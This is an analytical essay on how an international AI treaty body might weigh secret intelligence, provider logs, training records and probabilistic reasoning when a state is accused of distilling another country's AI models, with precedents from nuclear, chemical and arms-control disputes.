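The IAEA used intelligence more successfully against North Korea. In 1992 its inspectors analysed plutonium samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images also appeared to show a disguised waste site. In February 1993 the Agency showed the images to its Board in a closed meeting, and the Board demanded access to two sites. North Korea refused, and in April the Board found it in non-compliance. The images helped to justify the demand for access, while the finding could draw on the inspectors' own measurements and North Korea's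 open refusal. An AI treaty could sensibly use intelligence in the same way, to support demands for access, and base findings on inspectors' evidence and the state's response.

In Iran's case, the difficulty was disclosure. In 2005 the United States gave the Agency material on what were later called the "alleged studies", which included work on explosives and on a missile's re-entry vehicle. Iran called the documents forgeries. The Agency could not give Iran copies of much of the material because the governments that had supplied it would not agree, and by 2009 its director general was complaining that these restrictions were delaying the investigation. The Agency later gathered information from more than ten states and judged it credible overall. But for years Iran could dismiss the documents without addressing their details, and the Agency could not tell whether Iran had good answers. Showing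 the accused state the substance of an allegation therefore helps the investigators as well.

The "yellow rain" case shows the danger of relying on a test that outsiders have not repeated. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which one American laboratory had found the toxins. British government scientists later found none in the samples they tested, and the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen from the droppings of wild bees. Some analysts still defend the accusation, which the United States has never withdrawn. If an agency's case depends on a secret test of a student model, independent laboratories should repeat the test and look for an innocent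 explanation, which would usually be contamination.

The treaty at issue in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile had no neutral judge. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. It did not name the missile publicly until late 2017, but said it had privately given Russia details, including test coordinates. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister, but American officials did not attend because inspecting a canister could not establish the missile's range. NATO accepted the American account, Russia rejected it, and the treaty ended that August. The treaty's dispute commission consisted only of the parties, so no third party could examine the secret evidence alongside Russia's answer.

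### Substantiating a public accusation

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, wrote that accusations of wrongful cyber acts against states "should be substantiated". They added that showing an activity originated in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The norm is voluntary and does not specify how much evidence a state should give, or to whom. American and British government lawyers have since argued that international law does not require a state to disclose the evidence behind an attribution.

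The law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack should have to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. She would welcome an international attribution body only as a supplement to the governments, companies and researchers who already attribute cyberattacks, because each can catch the others' mistakes.

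The distillation advisory falls short of that standard because it publishes so little of its evidence. Cross-checking is also harder than in Eichensehr's cases, because only the provider has its model's logs, whereas security companies around the world can often examine the same malicious software. A treaty body with its own examiners therefore matters more for distillation than for most cyberattacks.

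### Rules for closed evidence

The treaty body should not make a public finding based on intelligence alone. It could open an inquiry based on a secret report, and perhaps order access, but a finding that a state violated the treaty needs some evidence that the state can examine. The obvious objection is that intercepted messages may be the only evidence of what a government knew, so the rule would protect any discreet state.

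Formal notice with names, dates and accounts solves much of this problem. If the training continued afterwards and China neither investigated nor explained itself, the treaty body could conclude, without secret evidence of what officials knew, that China had knowingly allowed it. However, notice cannot prove that China knew about training that finished before the notice arrived, and a government that investigates honestly and finds nothing has not knowingly allowed anything.

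If the accuser relies on intelligence, the treaty body should require corroborating evidence with a different origin. The accuser should therefore tell the examiners where each item came from, including whether it came from a company.

Cleared experts from countries to which neither party objects should examine the secret material in a closed session. They would read the original reports in a secure room and question the analysts who wrote the assessment. They should ask whether a source saw the events or only heard about them, what other explanations the analysts considered, and whether any agency disagreed. The last question would have been valuable in 2002, when specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted the CIA's view that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium.

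The experts would still see only what the accuser chose to show them. The accuser should have to certify that it has disclosed any contrary assessment, and the treaty body should be able to reopen a finding if the certificate proves false. If the accuser refuses to show a document at all, the body should decide as if the document did not exist.

The accused state should receive a summary specific enough to answer. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained as terrorism suspects partly on secret evidence. The Court held that a detainee could not challenge the allegations effectively if the open material consisted only of general assertions and the decision depended decisively on the secret material. An accused state needs details for the same reason. China, for example, could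 do little to answer a claim that "intelligence indicates government awareness". If the summary said that a named ministry received a briefing in March on how a developer had used Claude's outputs, China could produce the ministry's records or show that the briefing was about something else. If such a summary would expose an informant, the accuser has to choose between protecting the informant and using the evidence.

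Finally, the accuser should state a probability and a confidence level for each element separately. American agencies would need to do little new work, because ODNI already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and explain their uncertainty. A hypothetical judgment on the state's role might read: "It is likely (55–80%) that the ministry knew of the campaign by March. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one source with indirect access." The treaty body would then know to look for a second source before relying on the figure.

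## How an accused state can contest the evidence

China has so far answered the accusations in general terms. On 9 September 2026, the day after the American agencies published their advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry came closer to a legal defence when its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 2026).

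*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) noted that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the charges against individual companies, and that no company was known to have done so. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. In June, Alibaba had not answered Global Times' questions about Anthropic's letter when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

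A treaty body should give this silence little weight. A company has no duty to answer an advisory, and this one contains no account numbers or log extracts for the company to check. Silence would carry more weight after a formal notice that included them.

The closest thing to a company rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, after the White House accused the company in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and sarcastically concluded that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

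Xian's starting date is doubtful, because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, five weeks before K3. (Chen and Li mention temporary American export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which may be why he counted from July.) Distillation also doesn't require training a model from scratch. A developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on the teacher's answers in the last weeks before release. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1 from an existing model in about 80 hours on 512 chips. Xian's argument still makes it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3's earlier training. A better argument for Moonshot is that the only attempt to distil Fable described in Anthropic's own September report is by Z.AI.

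### The general objections

The objection that the United States has shown no evidence is strongest against the advisory. If the accuser bears the burden of proof and submits only conclusions, China can win without explaining anything. The objection is weaker against the providers, who have at least published counts and descriptions of the traffic. It fails against the papers in which Chinese researchers describe training on OpenAI's outputs. The objection would decide the case only if the United States submitted no more evidence than it has already published.

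The commerce ministry's claim that the accusations lack a legal basis is correct as far as treaties go, since none forbids distillation. An accused state could still make this claim about earlier conduct after a treaty entered into force, because a state can breach only an obligation that bound it at the time. The model clause would therefore not apply to training that had already finished, or to any of the campaigns in the published accusations. A developer could also go on selling a model it had distilled earlier, because the clause doesn't forbid sale. The United States might still use the old campaigns to show how a developer obtains accounts, but it would need new exchanges and a new student model to prove a breach.

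The double-standards argument has more substance than American officials tend to allow. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the models Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites Composer 2, a model from the American company behind the programming tool Cursor. The company did not acknowledge that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found Kimi's internal name in the model's responses. According to Chen and Li, China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

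The American reply is that the complaint is about distilling without permission. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the disclosure where it accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts and breaking its terms. Composer 2 is a poor comparison because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to build on, and starting from a model's weights differs from training on its outputs. Alpaca and Vicuna are better examples for China, since OpenAI's terms already restricted the use of its outputs to develop competing models. But both were small research projects that an annex of covered models would probably leave out.

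Even a proven double standard would not excuse a breach, because one party's violation does not cancel another's. But it would justify China in bringing its own claim and demanding that examiners apply the same tests to American models. China might have evidence for such a claim. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS for possible teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ ranked highest, though a shared ancestor could explain that.

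Fudan University also argues that distillation cannot replace real innovation, and lists DeepSeek's advances in model architecture. This is a fair answer to the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. But it is no defence under the model clause, because a developer can breach the clause by training on large numbers of Claude's answers, however innovative its architecture is.

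### What DeepSeek disclosed about its data

DeepSeek has given the most substantial reply of any accused company. In September 2025, *Nature* published its paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). An appendix to the longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that the training data for V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text. Some pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not intentionally include such answers in the "cooldown", the last phase of a base model's training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning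 examples from OpenAI's models.

The paper's best evidence for the defence is R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers in the required format. This stage used no reasoning from a teacher model, and R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To address the suspicion that V3-Base had already learned o1's reasoning from the web, DeepSeek repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released before o1. These experiments make it credible that a developer could produce a reasoning model without o1's outputs.

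They do not prove that DeepSeek did so with R1. The statement about synthetic text covers only V3-Base, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before R1's reinforcement learning and later fine-tuned again on a broader mixture. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because the path from V3 to R1 remains unclear. The report also quotes a DeepSeek policy under which the company licenses data sets from third parties. The policy may concern other models or training stages, but examiners would want to see the contracts, since vendors allegedly sold Claude transcripts to SenseTime.

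The denial is also narrow. It covers OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google, and it rules out intentional inclusion only in the cooldown. If DeepSeek noticed the OpenAI answers before training, it could have tried to filter them out, so the United States could argue that this contamination was avoidable. The treaty body should treat both DeepSeek's statement and OpenAI's account of its logs as relevant testimony from interested parties that have not produced the underlying records.

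### The dates in the advisory

China could challenge the facts most effectively by comparing release dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least nine of the twelve American models came out after both, so they cannot have contributed to the original versions.

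Later versions explain part of the list. DeepSeek's update log dates V3-0324 to 24 March 2025 and R1-0528 to 28 May. The company then released V3.1, which was available on Google Cloud by 28 August, according to Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1*. DeepSeek announced that it was using V3.1 for both its chat and reasoning services, so R1-0528 appears to be the last version of R1.

The release dates of the American models are easy to check. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Nolan, 2025) gives the model's launch date as 29 September 2025. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives the same date, and its dates for comparison models match the releases of Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. In the table, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" are assumed to be versions of GPT-4.1.

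| Alleged teacher | Release | Within the alleged period? | First DeepSeek release it could have helped train |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Yes | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | Yes | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano | April 2025 | Yes | R1-0528, May 2025 |
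| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Yes | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Borderline | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | V3.2, December 2025 |

An allegation that two student models were each trained on the outputs of twelve teacher models contains 24 charges. Four are impossible whichever version of R1 is meant, because Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the last one. Those four models could have helped to train V3 only if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, and then the alleged period is wrong for at least three of them.

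The agencies may have given too early an end date for a campaign that continued through 2025, in which case the charge about later versions of V3 could be substantially right. Or somebody may have listed every American model that DeepSeek used for any purpose. Developers routinely compare their products with new rivals, so such a list would not be evidence of training. Access before release is conceivable, but it would hardly have supplied much data from three models by two companies. The treaty body cannot tell from the advisory which of these explanations is correct.

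The entry on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version, M2.1, might again explain the discrepancy.

These mistakes do not disprove the charge that DeepSeek trained V3 on GPT-4o or affect Anthropic's logs, but they make the agencies' unsupported claims weaker evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose careful agencies would list 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones. An entry in their advisory would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise a 50% probability to 90%. If the mistakes suggest that the agencies would list 40% of false cases, the ratio falls to 90/40 = 2.25 and the probability to about 69%. An error about one teacher model therefore weakens the agencies' unsupported claims about the others.

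The treaty body should let the United States correct the list before examiners test anything, provided that it explains the error.

China could make a different argument about GPT-oss-20b, which is on Moonshot's list. OpenAI published the model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on its answers with permission. Moonshot's student might then resemble OpenAI's closed models for a lawful reason. Examiners could test this explanation by adding students of GPT-oss-20b to their controls. They should also ask how the agencies learned of the use, since use of a privately run copy would not appear in OpenAI's logs.

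### Custody objections: the Syrian precedent

Syria and Russia spent years contesting the OPCW's findings on chemical weapons, and many of their objections concerned the custody of samples. After a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW's fact-finding team judged a visit too dangerous. It accepted samples from people who said they had collected them at the site, but could not fully verify how the samples had been handled before it received them. Russia and Syria argued that this broke the OPCW's own standards and that some of the suppliers sided with the opposition. They raised similar objections to the later report on Ltamenah, and denied that the member states had the authority to create the team that wrote it.

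The objection to the samples was reasonable, but the finding on sarin did not depend on them alone. Members of the team had attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and watched medical staff take samples from survivors. Material from the site that Syria itself handed over also contained sarin. Investigators then found by-products that matched the Syrian government's way of making sarin, which a forger would have struggled to imitate. The complaint about Ltamenah was weaker because Syria had refused to cooperate with the investigators and then criticised them for working at a distance.

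China could object to provider logs on the same grounds, and more strongly, because the provider is the alleged victim and also collected the evidence and holds it. Hashes deposited before the dispute, payment processors' records and details that the provider could hardly have invented would partly answer the objection. For example, if the logs contain unpublished code and examiners find the same code in the developer's own archive, the match supports the logs much as the by-products supported the samples. The accused state can also ask whether matching network addresses belong to a reseller that several developers shared.

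A gap in the chain of custody should normally reduce the weight of a record but not exclude it. But if the only evidence linking the exchanges to a developer has such a gap, the treaty body should not base a public finding on it. The treaty should also state the examiners' powers expressly, so that a party cannot dispute their mandate after seeing their conclusions.

### Records that could clear a developer

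Besides criticising the evidence, an accused developer can open its training records to neutral examiners and try to show how it made the model. Useful records include the training data, the code and settings, contracts with data suppliers, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check such records, called "proof of training data". The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data in order and a series of checkpoints, and commits to it with a hash. Examiners choose a segment between two checkpoints, repeat the training on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the second checkpoint. They can also run a test that takes less computation. Models predict text unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect casts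 doubt on the declared data.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer hid a teacher model's outputs in 20 of them. If examiners repeat 50 segments chosen at random, they have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 20. Repeating 150 segments raises the chance to about 95% and takes 15% of the original training compute.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat than training the base model, and most of the alleged distillation would have happened during fine-tuning. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data at $294,000, not counting the base model. A treaty body could afford to repeat that work. But reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce than fine-tuning, because the model generates its own training text by random sampling and small numerical differences accumulate.

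Later research has addressed parts of the problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to make training runs match exactly on different types of chip, though only for small models. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs that would let a developer prove it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

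| Evidence from the developer | What it can show | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hashes of data and checkpoints | Nobody changed the records after that date | Very little, if the developer began in time | Whether the records were complete |
| Repeated training segments | The declared data produced those checkpoints | A share of the original computing cost | Who wrote the declared data |
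| A search for the provider's exchanges | Whether known outputs are in the data | Supervised access to valuable secrets | Paraphrased outputs, and exchanges the provider did not keep |
| Contracts and data-generation logs | A lawful source for the training text | Staff time, exposure of suppliers | Whether the suppliers told the truth |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The developer followed the stated procedure | Prohibitive for large models at present | Who wrote the data |

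Repeating the training cannot reveal where the text came from. A developer could declare Claude's answers as the work of its own staff, and the repeated run would still match. The developer could also train a small, undeclared model on Claude's answers and use that model to write the declared data. If the annex of covered models did not include the small model, the developer might not have breached the model clause.

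Complete records of a developer's computing would not prove that no distillation took place either. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. One extra pass over 10 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers would have added less than 0.07% to the training computation, too little for examiners to notice in a data centre's records. An innocent developer can therefore show that distillation is less likely but can seldom rule it out, and the treaty body should not require it to.

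Access must also protect both companies' secrets. The developer does not want Anthropic to read its training data, and Anthropic does not want to hand a suspected distiller millions of Claude's answers. Neutral experts could bring the exchanges with Claude to the developer's site, search the training data for them on computers with no outside connection, and report only the number and type of matches. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access" offer a model. An inspected state may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and limit what inspectors see, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. These rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested, so their value in a serious dispute is untested.

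### When refusal counts against the state

If China refused even this kind of access, the United States would ask for an adverse inference. International tribunals have differed over how readily to draw one. When Britain withheld naval orders in the Corfu Channel case on grounds of secrecy, the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion against it from the refusal itself. In a 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that a panel may infer that information a government withheld would have damaged its case, but it let stand the panel's decision not to.

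How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often innocent developers would refuse too. Suppose 90% of guilty developers would reject a demand to hand over all their training data, and 60% of innocent ones would also reject it to protect their secrets. The likelihood ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 50% to only 60%. If a neutral expert instead offers a narrow search that reports only matches, perhaps only 10% of innocent developers would refuse. If 90% of guilty developers still would, the ratio is 90/10 = 9, and a refusal raises the probability from 50% to 90%. The accuser therefore also has reason to want fair terms, since they make a refusal much stronger evidence.

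The accuser should first produce enough evidence to justify a search for records, including the version of the student model, the period and a sample of the exchanges. The treaty body should then identify the records it wants, confirm that they exist and that the state can obtain them, offer protected access, and warn of the consequences of refusal. China could not rely on its own restrictions on sending data to foreign authorities, because a state's domestic law does not excuse it from its treaty obligations. China could fairly ask for time to obtain records from a private company.

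A developer that deleted its training records before it had any duty to keep them has not refused to produce them, but deletion after notice is suspicious. The treaty could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring developers of covered models to keep their training records for several years. Failing to keep them would then itself be a breach, and the body could establish it without guessing what the records contained.

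The treaty body should also infer only what the missing evidence could have shown. If a company withholds its training data, the body may infer that the data contained the teacher model's outputs, but not that the ministry knew about them. The same rule should apply to the accuser. If Anthropic refuses to let neutral examiners read the exchanges behind its totals, the body may infer that those exchanges would not have supported the charge.

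## Weighing the evidence and wording the finding

Once both sides have submitted their evidence, the treaty body has to combine it into one conclusion and put that conclusion into words. Much can go wrong in both steps, even if every log and test is sound.

### A worked case

Suppose a provider accuses a foreign developer of training a particular student model on the outputs of the provider's teacher model, and the provider's home state brings the case under the model clause. All numbers in this case are assumed. The parties agree that the developer had no permission and that both models are covered.

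The treaty body starts at even odds on whether the developer obtained the outputs in volume. The provider's logs have a likelihood ratio of 100, so the odds become 100 to 1, a probability of 99%.

Next, the body assumes that the developer had the outputs and asks whether it trained the student on them. The body again starts at even odds. The behavioural tests have a combined likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The probability that the developer both obtained the outputs and used them is 0.99 × 0.86, or about 85%.

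The state could be responsible for directing the training or for knowingly allowing it. The body thinks it unlikely that the government directed the training, so it starts at odds of 1 to 9. Intelligence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, so the whole charge that the state directed the training has a probability of 0.85 × 0.18, about 15%. For the charge that the state knowingly allowed the training, the body assumes a probability of 70%. This includes the possibility that the state directed it, since a government that orders something also knows about it. The whole charge then has a probability of 0.85 × 0.70, about 59%.

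Multiplying is correct here because each probability assumes that the earlier facts are true. In *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, Schwartz and Sober (2017) point out that the elements of a legal claim usually depend on one another, so a fact-finder should multiply conditional probabilities like these.

The case against the company meets the 75% threshold that the cost rule suggested for a public finding, but the case against the state does not. Two more kinds of evidence could change this. One is a marked-output test whose positive result could not be explained by contamination, such as the lottery between two versions of a detail. Suppose the test detects 80% of distilled students and wrongly flags 1.6% of other models. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 50, and a negative one a ratio of about 1/5. The other is a set of training records that examiners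 have checked and found free of the teacher's outputs. If 90% of innocent developers could produce such records and 10% of guilty ones could fake them well enough to pass, the records have a ratio of 1/9.

| Evidence of training | Company obtained and used the outputs | State knowingly allowed it | State directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests only | 85% | 59% | 15% |
| Plus a positive marked-output test | 99% | 69% | 18% |
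| Plus a negative marked-output test | 54% | 38% | 10% |
| Plus clean training records | 40% | 28% | 7% |
| Plus a positive marked-output test and clean records | 96% | 67% | 17% |

Even a nearly perfect test of the student model leaves the probability of the charge against the state below 75%, because the probability that the state knew is only 70%. The accuser would do better to look for evidence that the state knew. If the minutes of a meeting raised the probability that it knew to 90%, the charge would reach 76% without any marked-output test.

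The treaty body should be suspicious of the 96% in the last row. If the student carries the marks but the records contain no marked text, one of the two pieces of evidence is probably misleading. The developer may have hidden a data set, or the marked exchanges may have leaked. The examiners should find out which before anyone relies on the product of the two ratios.

### Counting the same evidence twice

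Likelihood ratios can be multiplied without adjustment only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes two convictions, later reversed, in which experts ignored this condition. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features, including a man with a beard and a man with a moustache, and concluded that one couple in 12 million would have all six. But men with beards often have moustaches. In the British case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician squared the 1 in 8,543 risk of one natural death to get 1 in 73 million for two, though a family's genes or surroundings could make both deaths more likely.

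Behavioural tests of a student model can be related in the same way. Suppose one test checks the name a model gives itself and another checks its style. Each flags 80% of distilled students, 80% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones, and a fifth of undistilled models are contaminated. Each test alone then has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, and a likelihood ratio of 4. If the results are independent within each kind of model, 64% of distilled students and 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 13% of undistilled models trigger both tests. The combined ratio is therefore 64/13, or about 4.9, rather than the 16 that multiplying the two ratios would give. The second test adds very little because contamination causes false alarms in both, so the worked case uses one ratio for all the behavioural tests.

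Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, recommends evaluating related evidence jointly to avoid double counting. The rule is

ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B given A

A provider might publish its logs and a study of the student's style, and a government agency might then publish an advisory based on both. On its own, the advisory could deserve a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the agency only read the provider's material, it would have published the same advisory whether or not the material was right, so the advisory's ratio is 1 once the treaty body has the logs and the study. If the body multiplied by 9 anyway, the odds of training would rise from 6:1 to 54:1, and the probability from 86% to 98%, without any new evidence.

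The logs and the study are not fully independent, because the provider's analysts use the logs to decide which student model to suspect, and analysts who expect a resemblance may find one. Testing the models under code numbers removes most of that problem.

The American accusations may contain an example. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", so the agencies may have based part of their September advisory on Anthropic's data.

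The treaty body could also make the opposite mistake of discounting real corroboration. Lazic gives the example of two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. If both were lying, they would be unlikely to invent the same details, so together they can be more convincing than one would expect from their separate ratios. Similar reasoning would apply if two providers traced traffic to the same obscure server before speaking to each other.

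### When every element passes and the charge fails

Suppose the probability of the state's knowledge in the worked case had been 80% instead of 70%. Outputs obtained (99%), training (86%) and knowledge (80%) would each pass the 75% threshold, but the whole charge would have a probability of only 68%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. Irvine notes in a University of Chicago dissertation that some American states' instructions to decision-makers have this problem, because they apply the standard both to each element and to the claim as a whole.

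The simplest approach is to apply the standard of proof to each element without calculating the probability that all of them are true. Lazic doubts that anyone needs this joint probability if the law requires proof only of each claim, and regards the choice as one of policy. This rule is easy to apply and makes the body give reasons on every element. Its weakness is that the result depends on how finely the drafters divided the clause, since each extra element can meet the standard and still make it less likely that all of them are true.

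Schwartz and Sober argue for the opposite rule, building on an observation Dale Nance made in 1986. Under their rule, the claimant must prove the whole claim as well as each element, which removes the paradox. Critics consider this hard on claimants, who in a civil case with four independent elements would have to prove each to about 84% on average to reach 50% overall. Schwartz and Sober answer that the elements are seldom independent, so the gap between the two figures is usually smaller. It is also fair that an extra element makes a charge harder to prove, because it adds another way for the charge to be false.

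Others have proposed changing the mathematics. L. Jonathan Cohen, who started the modern debate in 1977, wanted a different kind of probability for legal proof, but few scholars adopted his system. Kevin Clermont's *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. A claim is then as strong as its weakest element, which would be 80% in the example. This suits questions of degree, and "in volume" may be one. But whether a developer trained on Claude's answers is a yes-or-no question of fact, and doubts about separate facts add up.

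Lazic also offers a solution that multiplies odds. If two claims each have a probability of 70%, he multiplies 0.7/0.3 by itself and gets 5.4 to 1 for the plaintiff. But this is the probability that both claims are true (49%) divided by the probability that both are false (9%). It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true. In a distillation case, that includes the most important possibility, that the company did the training and the government did not know.

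Edward Cheng would keep that possibility but compare the charge with each alternative separately. In the example, the charge at 68% is four times as likely as its closest rival, that the company trained the student without the state's knowledge (17%). But splitting the defence into several stories makes each of them less likely. If the probability of knowledge were 55%, the charge would be 47% likely and its closest rival 38%, so a body that followed Cheng's rule for civil cases would find a breach that probably did not happen.

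The table applies these rules to the example, using odds of 3 to 1 as the equivalent of 75%.

| Rule | Figure the body compares with the threshold | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Each element separately | 99%, 86% and 80% | Yes |
| Weakest element (Clermont) | 80% | Yes |
| Multiplied odds (Lazic) | 2,400 to 1 | Yes |
| Charge against its closest rival (Cheng) | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| Whole charge (Schwartz and Sober) | 68% | No |

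Under Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory of relative plausibility, the fact-finder compares each side's complete explanation of the evidence instead of judging each element separately. This is probably closest to how judges think, and it pushes the accused to offer an explanation instead of a bare denial. But a government may not know how a private company made its model, and the more plausible of two poor explanations can still be wrong. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice refused to base its decision only on which of two countries was more likely to have fired the missile.

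The whole-charge rule is best for a treaty body. A wrong finding harms the state whether the mistake was about the logs, the student or the ministry, so the standard of proof should cover all three together. The body should still publish its reasons for each element, assuming that the previous one is true.

### Objections to numerical proof

Many lawyers would reject this arithmetic. Allen and Pardo complain that the decision-maker makes up the numbers. Lazic replies that a theory without numbers leaves open how to weigh the evidence. This only partly answers the complaint, because a judge who writes "convincing" does not give the impression of having measured anything.

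A better reply is to try a range of numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for starting odds. Suppose the body in the original worked case is unsure what starting odds to use for training. At odds of 1 to 3, the probability that the company obtained and used the outputs falls from 85% to 66%. At 3 to 1, it rises to 94%. The probability that the state knowingly allowed the training stays below 75%, ranging from 46% to 66%. Within this range, the choice of starting odds changes the body's conclusion about the company but not its conclusion about the state. The body should therefore look for more evidence about the company before publishing anything.

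Starting odds can also be unfair. A court that assigned a higher initial probability of guilt to members of an ethnic group would convict more innocent members of that group on the same evidence. The treaty body would do something similar if it started at higher odds because a developer was Chinese. It should set the starting odds for each stage of a case in advance and use the same odds for every party.

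A high probability may also not be enough by itself. In a thought experiment by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one picked at random. Suppose examiners proved distillation by four of a country's five leading developers. The fifth might look 80% likely to have done it, but a finding based on the other four's conduct would give developers no reason to obey the rule. ByteDance's reported ban on distilling competitors' models, for example, would not protect it from such a finding. The body should therefore require evidence about the particular developer and student model, regardless of the industry's record.

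Lazic suggests discounting a file that is missing evidence by raising its likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the behavioural ratio of 6 becomes √6, about 2.4, and the probability of training falls from 86% to 71%. He concedes that the right power is hard to choose. The treaty body might prefer to list the missing evidence and explain who could have supplied it.

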